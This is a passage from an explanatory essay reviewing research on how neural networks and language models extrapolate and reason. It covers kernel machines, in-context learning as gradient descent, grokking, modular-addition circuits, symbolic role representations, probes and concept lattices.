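where $d_k(u)$ is the length of the shortest route to junction $u$ in at most $k$ steps, and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the road from $v$ to $u$. Graph neural networks have a similar structure. They keep a vector for each junction and update it from the vectors of neighbouring junctions, usually by adding up the neighbours' contributions. If the designer replaces that sum with a minimum, the learned part only has to learn $d + w$, which is linear. With the sum, it has to learn the minimum itself, which is not.

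Both designs can do well on road networks like those in training, but the design with the built-in minimum does far better on road networks with new sizes, layouts and road lengths. Changing the input can also improve extrapolation. When Xu and colleagues trained neural networks to predict how objects move under gravity, they calculated a force-like term from the masses and positions and supplied it as an input. The term added no new information, but it made the remaining task nearly linear, and the neural networks then extrapolated better.

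These results make the contrast between geometry and rules less sharp. A network of vectors trained by gradient descent can follow an algorithm on inputs unlike its training data if each learned part only has to continue a straight line. However, people chose to build the minimum into the network because they knew the algorithm. Xu and colleagues did not test transformers, but attention, a transformer's general-purpose operation for selecting information, might help in the same way with tasks that consist of retrieving and linking items, such as following a chain of premises from labradors to vertebrates.

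The straight-line theorem is also hard to apply to a language model. The model's input vectors come from a fixed table, so no prompt contains a word vector three times longer than any in training. Most language models also normalise the residual stream before each layer, which cancels the effect of its length. An unfamiliar prompt is usually a new combination of familiar tokens, which the theorem does not cover because it describes moving ever further in one direction.

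### Falling back on a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended towards the best single answer that a network could give without looking at the input at all:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(c, y_i)$$

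Here $y_i$ is the correct answer to training example $i$, and the loss $L$ measures how bad the answer $c$ would be for that example. For a classifier, $c^*$ is the proportion of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it is 10% for each.

The pattern held across eight datasets, mostly of images, though one consisted of Amazon reviews classified by a small transformer. Kang and colleagues trace it to the networks' later layers, where the weights respond strongly to a limited set of directions that activations from familiar inputs tend to follow. Activations from unfamiliar inputs fall partly outside these directions and shrink from layer to layer. This leaves the effect of the constants that the network adds regardless of the input, and in the networks they examined, these constants alone produced an output close to $c^*$. Exceptions included adversarial inputs,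 which are designed to mislead the network.

This result and the straight-line result lead to different predictions. For $x^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1, with squared error, the best constant is the average value, 1/3, whereas the straight line reaches 5 at $x = 3$ and keeps rising. But the two results come from different kinds of changes to the inputs. Xu and colleagues made inputs ever larger along a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues used changes such as rotating digits, adding noise or replacing photographs with sketches, which alter the pattern in an image without making its numbers ever larger. Knowing only that an input is far from the training data is therefore not enough to predict a network's behaviour.

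Designers can use this reversion to the best constant prediction to make a network cautious. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, naming one at random gives an average reward of $(1 - 9 \times 4)/10 = -3.5$, so the best constant prediction assigns the highest reward to declining. As images became noisier, the network declined more often, while an ordinary classifier, which had no option to decline, kept naming classes.

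In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) looked for this behaviour in Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion weights. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small set of examples) to answer multiple-choice questions, and counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model did badly on it. In one version, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. On new questions, both versions favoured the right answer when the question was familiar. As questions became less familiar, the first version's answers moved towards an even spread over the four options, and the second's towards an equal split between B and C.

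The fallback thus came from the unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning, not from the average over all examples. Kang and colleagues got a similar result with trivia questions by labelling the unfamiliar ones "I don't know". When they gave that label to the same number of questions, chosen regardless of familiarity, how often the model said it no longer varied with familiarity. These experiments concern missing facts, so they do not establish that deduction fails in the same way, but they do suggest a test. If a model falls back on a default when a syllogism contains invented nouns, its verdicts on valid and invalid arguments should become more alike, whereas a model applying a rule that uses only form would still distinguish them.

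### The kernel-machine claim

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes a much broader claim. A kernel machine stores training examples and answers a new question $x$ by comparing it with each of them:

$$y(x) = \sum_i a_i\,K(x, x_i) + b$$

The kernel $K$ measures the similarity between $x$ and training example $x_i$, $a_i$ is the weight given to that example, and $b$ is a constant. Domingos argues that if trained networks are kernel machines, they memorise their training data and answer by comparing new inputs with it. That would support the view that language models only extrapolate from their training text.

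The argument follows a network's answer to $x$ through training. A step of gradient descent on example $x_i$ changes the weights $w$, and this also changes the answer to $x$. The effect is large if the two answers depend on the weights in similar ways, which the dot product of their gradients measures. In the limit of infinitely small steps,

$$\frac{d\,y(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\;\nabla_w y(x)\cdot\nabla_w y(x_i)$$

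where $t$ is training time and $\partial L/\partial y_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the answer to $x_i$. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final answer as the initial network's answer plus a sum of contributions from the training examples. The kernel is the dot product of the gradients, accumulated along the path that the weights took:

$$K(x, x_i) = \int \nabla_w y(x)\cdot\nabla_w y(x_i)\,dt$$

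The main weakness of Domingos's reading is that the path kernel depends on the path the network takes during training. An engineer normally chooses an ordinary kernel before training, which fixes the measure of similarity. The path kernel measures similarity using the network's own gradients, which change as the network learns. If training produced an internal variable for the middle term of a syllogism, the gradients would reflect it, and the kernel could treat two arguments with the same form as similar even if their nouns differed. The theorem would still hold, but it would no longer support the idea that the network merely matches stored examples.

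Domingos notes that in his formula $a_i$ and $b$ depend on the question $x$, unlike in a standard kernel machine. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret. They point out that the rate of change of the network's output at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine, while the finished network is a sum of many different ones. They also extend the result to training in finite steps, adding an error term that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. A million steps of size 0.001 give a sum of 1, so the error is not necessarily negligible.

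Even a true kernel machine can make correct predictions far from its training data. For example, the model $y = wx$ can start at $w = 0$ and be trained on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 2$. Training raises $w$ to 2, and that example contributes exactly $2x$ to the model's output at $x$. At $x = 1{,}000$ the model gives 2,000, which is correct if the task is doubling. The gradient of $wx$ with respect to $w$ is $x$, so the kernel grows with distance instead of shrinking. Whether such a model generalises depends on its kernel, and the theorem does not determine whether a language model's kernel reflects logical form. Courtois and colleagues found in their own experiments that networks solved simple tasks perfectly but failed on a harder one, recovering a shape from its boundary, when the shapes differed too much from those in training.

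### In-context learning as gradient descent

In-context learning means adapting to examples in a prompt. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that attention layers do this by running gradient descent on a second, temporary model that exists only in the activations. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, a learned model that itself runs an optimisation process.

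Suppose the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x$, and the temporary model is $y = Wx$ with $W = 0$ at the start. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the prediction for $x$ from zero to

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

An attention head without the softmax step can compute this directly. It scores each example by the dot product $x_i \cdot x$, multiplies the example's answer $y_i$ by that score and adds up the results.

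With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new input 3 and a learning rate of 0.4, the scores are 3 and 6. The layer therefore predicts $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$, which is correct for doubling. With the examples ½ → 1 and 1 → 2, the same layer predicts $0.2 \times (1 \times 1.5 + 2 \times 3) = 1.5$, although the correct answer is still 6. A single step with a fixed learning rate works well only when the size of the inputs suits that rate, whereas a rule for doubling would work for inputs of any size.

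To test whether training finds this construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer without softmax on prompts that each contained ten examples of a new, random linear function. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights did not make the predictions worse. When the inputs were larger than in training, the errors of the trained layer and of gradient descent grew in the same way. This last result is particularly good evidence, since two different algorithms could easily agree on familiar inputs and fail differently on unfamiliar ones.

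Networks with several such layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs to correct for the curvature of the error. The construction needs each input and its answer in a single token, but text normally puts them in separate tokens. A two-layer network with softmax in its first layer could handle separate tokens. Its first layer apparently copied each answer into the same token as its input, and its second layer performed one gradient step. Networks with softmax attention and normalisation throughout, as in a standard transformer, matched gradient descent less closely. Von Oswald and colleagues restrict their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems.

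Researchers do not agree on the algorithm even for those problems. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies a version of gradient descent that scales its steps differently in different directions. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues instead that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error and needs fewer steps. These accounts partly overlap, since the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues found also corrects for curvature. For classification, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may use a kernel form of gradient descent.

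Extending these results to pretrained language models is a much larger step. The small networks trained only on regression problems, so a regression algorithm was the best thing they could learn, while a language model trains on text of every kind. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* points out that it is hard even to state what learning gradient descent would mean for functions in general. Language models also often change their answers when the examples in a prompt are shuffled, although the sum in the construction is the same in any order. This counts against a step that uses all the examples at once, but not against gradient descent that processes them one after another.

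The prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use, shows how we could distinguish extrapolation from symbolic deduction. Suppose a model started from ordinary addition and took one gradient step on the two examples, with the two numbers and a constant as its inputs. A learning rate of about 0.018 would raise its answer for 8 + 3 from 11 to the expected 12. The same step would raise its answer for 1 + 1 from 2 to only about 2.2, because the correction depends on the size of the numbers. A model that had inferred the rule $a + b + 1$ would answer 3 for 1 + 1.

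## Training experiments: when a model learns a rule and when a shortcut

Because commercial training data is secret, researchers can generate the training examples themselves, usually starting from a network with random weights. They then know exactly what the network has seen and can hold back particular words, facts or combinations. They can also plant a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answers in training but fails elsewhere, and check whether the network relies on it.

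### A shortcut inside logic itself

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, used problems such as this: "Alice is smart. Alice is cautious. Anyone smart and cautious is sad. Is Alice sad?" All such problems can be solved by forward chaining, a procedure that starts from the given facts and repeatedly adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are already established. The adjectives are chosen at random, so knowing what they mean does not help.

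Zhang and colleagues first set the weights of BERT, an early transformer from Google, by hand. Each layer after the first performed one round of forward chaining, and the network solved every problem that needed up to ten rounds. They then trained BERT by gradient descent on randomly generated problems. One generator chose facts and rules first and worked out which conclusions followed. The other decided first which statements were true and then chose rules to fit. Either generator could produce any problem in the set, but with different frequencies. Accuracy depended on which one had supplied the training data:

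| Trained on | Tested on | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 66.9% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

One shortcut was to guess the answer from the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer is more often yes in problems with more rules. In the rules-first data, the answer was yes for 50% of problems with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. When Zhang and colleagues removed this correlation from most of the training data, accuracy on six-step answers-first problems rose from 57% to 68%. Removing every such correlation is not feasible, because combinations of features also correlate with the answer. The answer was yes for 91% of problems with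 15 facts, and for 99% of those that also had 58 rules of a certain average length. Balancing that one combination would require generating at least 56 times as many problems.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. It had certainly not learned a procedure that works for every problem, but the network trained on rules-first data was at least 99% accurate on answers-first problems of up to two steps. That accuracy would be hard to achieve by counting rules, so the network may have learned a few rounds of chaining and relied on statistics for the rest.

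### Exact addition on a circle

A network can also memorise answers first and find a rule much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Every number was an arbitrary symbol. Each network was trained on part of the table of results and tested on the rest. For division with 97 numbers and half of the table, it fitted the training examples within 1,000 steps but needed nearly a million to get the remaining entries right. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, however, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

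In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer added pairs of numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the pairs. The network represented the numbers as points on circles and added them by rotation.

On an ordinary clock, the number $a$ lies at an angle of $30a$ degrees, and the vector for an angle $\alpha$ is $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$. Adding a second number means turning its vector through $\alpha$. Let the second number have angle $\beta$, and split its vector into a horizontal and a vertical part:

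$$(\cos\beta, \sin\beta) = \cos\beta\,(1,0) + \sin\beta\,(0,1)$$

A turn through $\alpha$ moves $(1,0)$ to $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(-\sin\alpha, \cos\alpha)$. The turned vector is therefore

$$\cos\beta\,(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha) + \sin\beta\,(-\sin\alpha, \cos\alpha)$$

It now lies at the angle $\alpha + \beta$, so its two coordinates must be the cosine and sine of that angle:

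$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 9 + 5, the angles are 270° and 150°, and the vectors are $(0, -1)$ and $(-0.87, 0.5)$. The formulas give $(0.5, 0.87)$, which lies at 60°, or two o'clock. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same point on the circle as 60°, so wrapping around needs no extra step.

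To choose an answer, the network takes the dot product of the result with each candidate's vector. For a candidate at angle $\gamma$, this is $\cos(\alpha + \beta - \gamma)$, which equals 1 for the right answer and 0.87 for its neighbours on a 12-hour clock. With 113 numbers in order around one circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to be useful. The network instead uses five circles, on which adding one moves 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places. If the five circles are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

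Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also found that the circular mechanism grew gradually while the network still failed on new pairs. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, a pressure in training towards small weights, removed the memorised answers. Their networks generalised late only with weight decay or a similar pressure, although Power and colleagues' division network did so without weight decay.

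Here the network uses geometry to carry out an exact but narrow rule. All 113 numbers appeared in training, and the test used only new pairs of them. The network has no vector for a 114th number and no variable for the modulus, which a programmer would probably include.

A rule of this kind can also be hard to recognise. Earlier analyses of networks trained on multiplication found a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), those analyses used the wrong coordinates. Writing each number as a power of a fixed number turns multiplication into addition of exponents. On a clock with seven numbers, for example, $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, so $2 \times 6 = 3^5 = 5$. Ordering the numbers by exponent reveals a few clean frequencies. Networks can also learn different mechanisms for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal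 Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier work in which networks learned qualitatively different ways of adding when the training settings changed.

### Where a network stores its facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) looked for grokking in a task closer to everyday reasoning. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each. They trained the network on single facts, like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and on many two-step combinations, like "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The network had to complete each combination without writing down the intermediate name.

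The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it was right on at most 9% of new combinations of facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it was right on nearly all of them. However, the facts in these combinations had also appeared in other combinations during training. Wang and colleagues had set aside 5% of the facts, which the network saw only individually. It was never right on combinations of these facts, even after two million steps.

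In a second task, the network learned the ages and other attributes of 1,000 entities and had to determine which of two was younger. It again generalised late, but this time it also succeeded with entities whose ages it had seen only as single facts.

To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues replaced activations and observed how the output changed. In the two-step task, the lower layers looked up Barack's wife, and the upper layers then looked up Michelle's birth year. The second fact therefore had to be stored in the upper layers, but training gave the network no reason to store a fact there unless a training example had used it as the second step. In the age task, the lower layers looked up both ages in parallel, so one copy of each fact was enough. As this explanation predicts, the network also learned to combine the set-aside facts, though much more slowly, when Wang and colleagues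 forced its lower and upper halves to share weights.

Storage may also explain why the network stopped relying on memorisation. With 40,000 single facts and nine trained combinations for nearly every fact, memorising everything means storing about 380,000 items, while storing every fact twice takes only 80,000. The network generalised sooner when the training data contained more combinations per fact. With 18 per fact, it reached 97% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training combinations. Increasing the number of entities at a fixed ratio did not speed up generalisation in this way.

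The networks also inferred facts they had not been given. In a harder version of the age task, Wang and colleagues withheld the ages of some entities and supplied only comparisons with other entities. The network inferred most of the missing ages and was 99.3% accurate at comparing pairs of entities whose ages had been withheld.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes part of the explanation. It finds that transformers that share weights between layers use the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of data before and after grokking. It also reports that a network can grok without forming the general circuit. Late success on new combinations therefore does not establish how a network obtains its answers.

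The network failed at the two-step task because its upper layers lacked the fact needed to answer the second question, not because it was unable to chain premises. Those layers had received the right intermediate entity and the right second question. A syllogism states its premises in the prompt, where attention can retrieve them at any layer, so this problem need not arise.

### Varied data and internal roles

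Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked what makes a network develop internal variables. In their task, three tokens illustrate a pattern and two more begin another instance of it. The tokens were arbitrary, but if they were words, "fig oak oak, elm ash" should continue with "ash", because the pattern is ABB. "Fig oak fig, elm ash" follows ABA and should continue with "elm". Each prompt used newly selected tokens. Most of the networks used the architecture of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019.

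The trained transformer solved the task in two stages. Three attention heads in an early layer attended from the third token to the earlier token that matched it. Their outputs depended on the pattern and hardly at all on the tokens, as in the symbol abstraction heads of pretrained models. At the last position, the network then represented "elm" and "ash" in separate sets of directions for roles A and B. Under ABA, but not under ABB, later layers rotated these directions so that the output layer would read the required token. Li and Webb checked this with classifiers trained on one pattern and tested on the other. The classifiers tracked which token had which role in the first five layers and which token was the right answer in the last five.

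To test whether the network used the roles, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Call the averages $\hat{e}_A$ and $\hat{e}_B$, since the third token has role A in one pattern and role B in the other. On a new ABA prompt, they changed the activation $z$ at that token to

$$z - \hat{e}_A + \hat{e}_B$$

at every layer, and left the prompt itself alone. If the network represents the role separately from the token, it should now answer "ash" instead of "elm". The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network gives exactly the answer that the other pattern requires.

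Li and Webb varied the diversity of the training data in four ways:

| What varied | Flip rate with less diversity | Flip rate with more diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% with all tied | 98% with none tied |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

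The first row is the least informative because networks that saw few examples also failed on new prompts. For the second row, Li and Webb let some tokens appear only in role A during training and others only in role B. When this applied to every token, a network could identify the pattern from the third token without comparing it to any other. These networks were almost perfect on new prompts that kept the same role assignments, but their flip rate was near zero.

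In the reversed-role test, Li and Webb swapped the two groups, so that tokens which had always been A now appeared as B and a network relying on the shortcut would fail. Networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 and every token tied to a role failed this test. With larger vocabularies they passed it, even though the shortcut would still have worked throughout training. Learning a separate role for each of several thousand tokens is presumably harder than learning to compare two tokens, much as memorising every combination was less efficient for Wang and colleagues' network than storing its facts twice. Li and Webb also measured the flip rates in these experiments on reversed-role prompts, so the flip rates and the test results are not fully independent.

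The result for ten patterns has a different weakness. Those patterns, such as ABCBB, were five tokens long, while the original two were three, so either the number of patterns or their length could have raised the flip rate.

With small vocabularies, networks first solved the task without a role that the intervention could swap. If training continued long after they reached 95% accuracy, the flip rate rose sharply. This resembles grokking, except that the networks already handled new prompts before the switch, so accuracy alone would not have revealed it. The switch also happened without weight decay. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a much smaller two-layer transformer skipped the first phase and had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate, compared with 0% for the 12-layer network at the same point. The smaller network apparently lacked the capacity for the larger one's first solution.

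Li and Webb also tested whether attention was necessary. They removed its special features one at a time, and flip rates stayed at about 90% or higher. They then trained a multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers without attention that receives all the token vectors as one long list. It reached 100% in all five runs, and its flip rate fell in the same way when they tied tokens to roles. It needed about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, twice as many as the transformer.

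Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms arise mainly from diverse data rather than from architecture. The evidence is good for their task, but every prompt in the main comparison had five tokens in fixed places. Attention should help most when the relevant items can be anywhere in a prompt of any length, which they did not test. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, where networks had to find shortest routes, architecture made a large difference precisely when the size of the problem changed.

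A second task required variable binding, such as answering "tall" after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob". Li and Webb swapped an internal label for the first or second pair, and the flip rate fell from 100% to 44% when every token was fixed as either a name or an attribute. The perceptron again reached 100%.

A high flip rate shows that the network represents a role in much the same way for all tokens and that its answer depends on this representation. That meets the definition of a symbolic mechanism in a minimal form. But the network is only choosing between two patterns or two labels, which is much simpler than binding three terms and deriving a conclusion that the prompt does not contain.

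### From small networks to pretrained models

Experiments on small networks can show which solutions gradient descent can find and which features of the data favour them, but not which solution a large model has found for a given problem. For example, Li and Webb's transformers developed the same heads that pretrained models use to infer a pattern, but applied the pattern by rotation, whereas pretrained models apply it with two further kinds of heads. Li and Webb suspect that those heads would emerge only with more varied rules.

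Scale also changes several training conditions. In a language model's training text, some facts are far more common than others, and developers later train the model further by other methods. The text is far more diverse than any toy vocabulary, which should favour learning rules. But the model also has far more room to memorise answers, which delayed rule learning with Li and Webb's smallest vocabulary. Toy experiments do not determine which effect is stronger. Findings about late generalisation are also hard to extend to large models, because small networks typically need many passes over the same data to reach it, while a large model may be trained on much of its text only once or a few times.

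An intermediate approach is to train a pretrained model further on artificial problems and test it on ordinary language. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, using the eight-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They trained the models on written reasoning that larger models had produced for three kinds of puzzle. Deduction meant finding truth values that satisfy a set of logical formulas, induction meant continuing a number sequence, and abduction meant working back from a goal to the truth values that would make it true.

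Training on deduction transferred best. It improved results on the induction and abduction puzzles in nine of 16 set-ups each, while training on abduction improved deduction in four and induction in five. On five tests in ordinary language, deduction training at best raised Llama's average accuracy from 55.4% to 58.7% and Qwen's from 68.4% to 70.1%. These gains were modest and depended on the training method. With the same deduction material, another method lowered Llama's average to 48.9%, and three of the four methods made Qwen worse.

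It is also unclear whether the models improved because they learned deduction. The best average scores came from training on reasoning written by a larger Llama model that solved only 33% of the deduction puzzles itself, and Cao and colleagues did not remove its wrong solutions. They compared the trained models with the original models and with the larger ones, but not with models trained on equally long texts that contained no logic. The models may therefore have learned to work through problems in steps, which would help with many tasks whether or not the steps were valid.

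## Measuring geometry in pretrained models: directions, curves and trajectories

If a developer has published a pretrained model's weights, researchers can record the model's activations and measure how the distances, angles and directions among them change with the input. Several groups have found patterns that follow the logical structure of a text or task.

### Finding a direction

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents many properties as directions in activation space. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, gives a precise version that comes from earlier work by Kiho Park and others. A direction $d_m$ represents a property $m$ if, for every activation $h$ and every positive number $\alpha$,

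$$P(m \mid h + \alpha d_m) > P(m \mid h)$$

and if the same shift leaves the probability of every independent property unchanged. For example, moving an activation along a direction for "plural" should make a plural continuation more likely without making a French one more likely.

The simplest way to look for such a direction is the difference in means, which is the average activation for inputs that have the property minus the average for inputs that lack it. Suppose that each activation had only two numbers, that two sentences with the property gave $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 4)$, and that two without it gave $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 4)$. The averages are $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 2)$, so the difference in means is $(1, 0)$. Along this direction, the first two sentences score 1 and 3 and the other two score 0 and 2, so no cut-off separates the two groups.

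A linear probe is a classifier that learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ from labelled examples, and predicts the property when $w \cdot h + b$ is positive. With $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$, the two sentences with the property score 1 and the other two score −1. The probe separates them by using the second number to cancel variation unrelated to the property. The difference in means describes how activations shift on average, while the probe tests whether a flat boundary can separate the groups.

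Neither method shows that the model uses the information, and a probe can also succeed without detecting the property it was meant to detect. If there are fewer training examples than numbers in an activation, a linear probe can almost always separate them, even with random labels. Researchers therefore test probes on new examples, but the result depends on which examples they choose. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise correct answers from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. After training on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the probe was 83.7% accurate on new BoolQ questions but averaged only 50.6% across eight other question sets. Similarly, a probe trained to detect validity might have learned to detect plausibility instead if the two coincided in its training examples.

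### Concepts as regions

Xiong extends the hypothesis from single properties to whole concepts. Each yes-or-no attribute, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region of activation space where every point passes all of the concept's attribute tests. If the tests for dogs include every test for canines plus others, the region for dogs lies inside the region for canines. The region for labradors lies inside the region for dogs, so it also lies inside the region for canines. In this scheme the geometry guarantees the conclusion of a Barbara syllogism (all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C) without a separate rule.

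Xiong proves that such concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a broadest concept within both and a narrowest concept that includes both. But every table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces a lattice, even if the directions and thresholds behind the table are random, so the theorem provides no evidence about language models until someone compares the lattice with a real hierarchy.

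For this comparison, Xiong used WordNet, a database that connects English words by relations such as "is a", and took concepts from five domains: animals, plants, food, events and cognition. Xiong used OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose the attributes and decide which concepts had them, and treated its answers as correct. Xiong then tested whether directions in a model's vectors recover this table of concepts and attributes, and whether the recovered table yields the hierarchy. Xiong concludes that the vectors encode concept lattices. These tests don't require changing any activation, so the result concerns what the vectors contain, not how the model uses them.

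Because real vectors rarely separate cleanly, Xiong also defines a graded score for how far concept $A$ falls within concept $B$. Let $a_m$ and $b_m$ measure how strongly the two concepts align with attribute $m$, with each list of values scaled to length one. The score is

$$\text{Inclusion}(A, B) = \frac{\sum_m \varphi(b_m)\,\sigma(a_m)}{\sum_m \varphi(b_m)}$$

where $\varphi(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$ and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. It is high if $A$ has the attributes that matter most for $B$.

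This score does not preserve the guarantee. With two attributes, let $A$ be $(1, 0)$, $B$ be $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $C$ be $(0, 1)$. The score is 0.61 for $A$ in $B$ and 0.67 for $B$ in $C$, but 0.58 for $A$ in $C$. With a cut-off of 0.6, a system would accept "all A are B" and "all B are C" but reject "all A are C".

Such a lattice also stores facts about the world, whereas deduction has to start from the premises, true or not. Given "all canines are cats; all canines are dogs", a model that relied on its stored regions would reject the valid conclusion that some dogs are cats. The lattice could therefore cause content effects as easily as it could support deduction.

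### Circles and other curves

Some information cannot be represented along a single straight line. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and others on features that need more than one dimension, and mention colours, years and dates among the concepts that models appear to represent in several dimensions or along curves. A circle suits values that repeat in a cycle, such as the days of the week or the wrap-around numbers in the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed.

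Linear methods can miss information in a curved representation. Suppose a model placed spring at $(1, 0)$, summer at $(0, 1)$, autumn at $(-1, 0)$ and winter at $(0, -1)$. The average of the two mild seasons, spring and autumn, is $(0, 0)$, and so is the average of summer and winter. The difference in means is therefore zero, and no straight line separates the mild seasons from the others. A later layer could still distinguish them by comparing the absolute values of the two coordinates. A failed linear probe is thus weak evidence that a model lacks the information. Even when a probe succeeds, the result is weak evidence that the model uses what the probe found.

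### Reasoning as a path through a text

Zhou and colleagues looked for logic in how activations change from one sentence to the next. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 30 abstract arguments, each 8 to 16 steps long, and rewrite them on 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, which produced 2,430 texts. In the weather version of one argument, the step "if B, then C" became "If thunderclouds develop, then heavy rain occurs". In the finance version, the same step says that if a firm can pay its interest, it receives a bank loan.

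The tested models only read these texts and did not write any reasoning themselves. For each step $t$, Zhou and colleagues averaged the last layer's activations over the tokens of that step and called the result the position, $y_t$. They then calculated a velocity and a curvature:

$$v_t = y_t - y_{t-1}, \qquad c_t = \frac{2\sin\theta_t}{\lVert y_{t+1} - y_{t-1} \rVert}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the angle between $v_t$ and $v_{t+1}$. The curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle through three successive positions. For the positions $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the path turns 90 degrees, the circle's radius is 0.71, and the curvature is 1.41.

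To compare two texts, they used the average cosine between positions or velocities at matching steps, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For curvature they used the correlation between the two series of values. The scores for the small model Qwen3 0.6B were:

| Texts that share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
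| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Logic, with the steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Texts in the same language have similar positions, while texts with the same logic have the most similar velocities and curvatures. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their view that logic controls velocity, and conclude that models have learned logical structure beyond the surface of the text.

Subtraction alone could explain why language matters so little for velocity. If German text added roughly the same vector $g$ to every position, that vector would cancel from the velocity, because $(y_t + g) - (y_{t-1} + g) = y_t - y_{t-1}$, and from the curvature as well. The low scores for language and topic are therefore not evidence about logic, so the claim about logic depends on the scores for texts that share an argument.

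A velocity score of 0.17 is low, equivalent to an angle of about 80 degrees. It is probably not due to chance, because random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.03 in magnitude, and shuffling the steps reduced the score to 0.02. But most of the change from one step to the next depends on something other than the argument's logic. The curvature score of 0.53 is more impressive, though each correlation uses at most 14 values, because an argument of 16 steps has only 14 sets of three successive positions.

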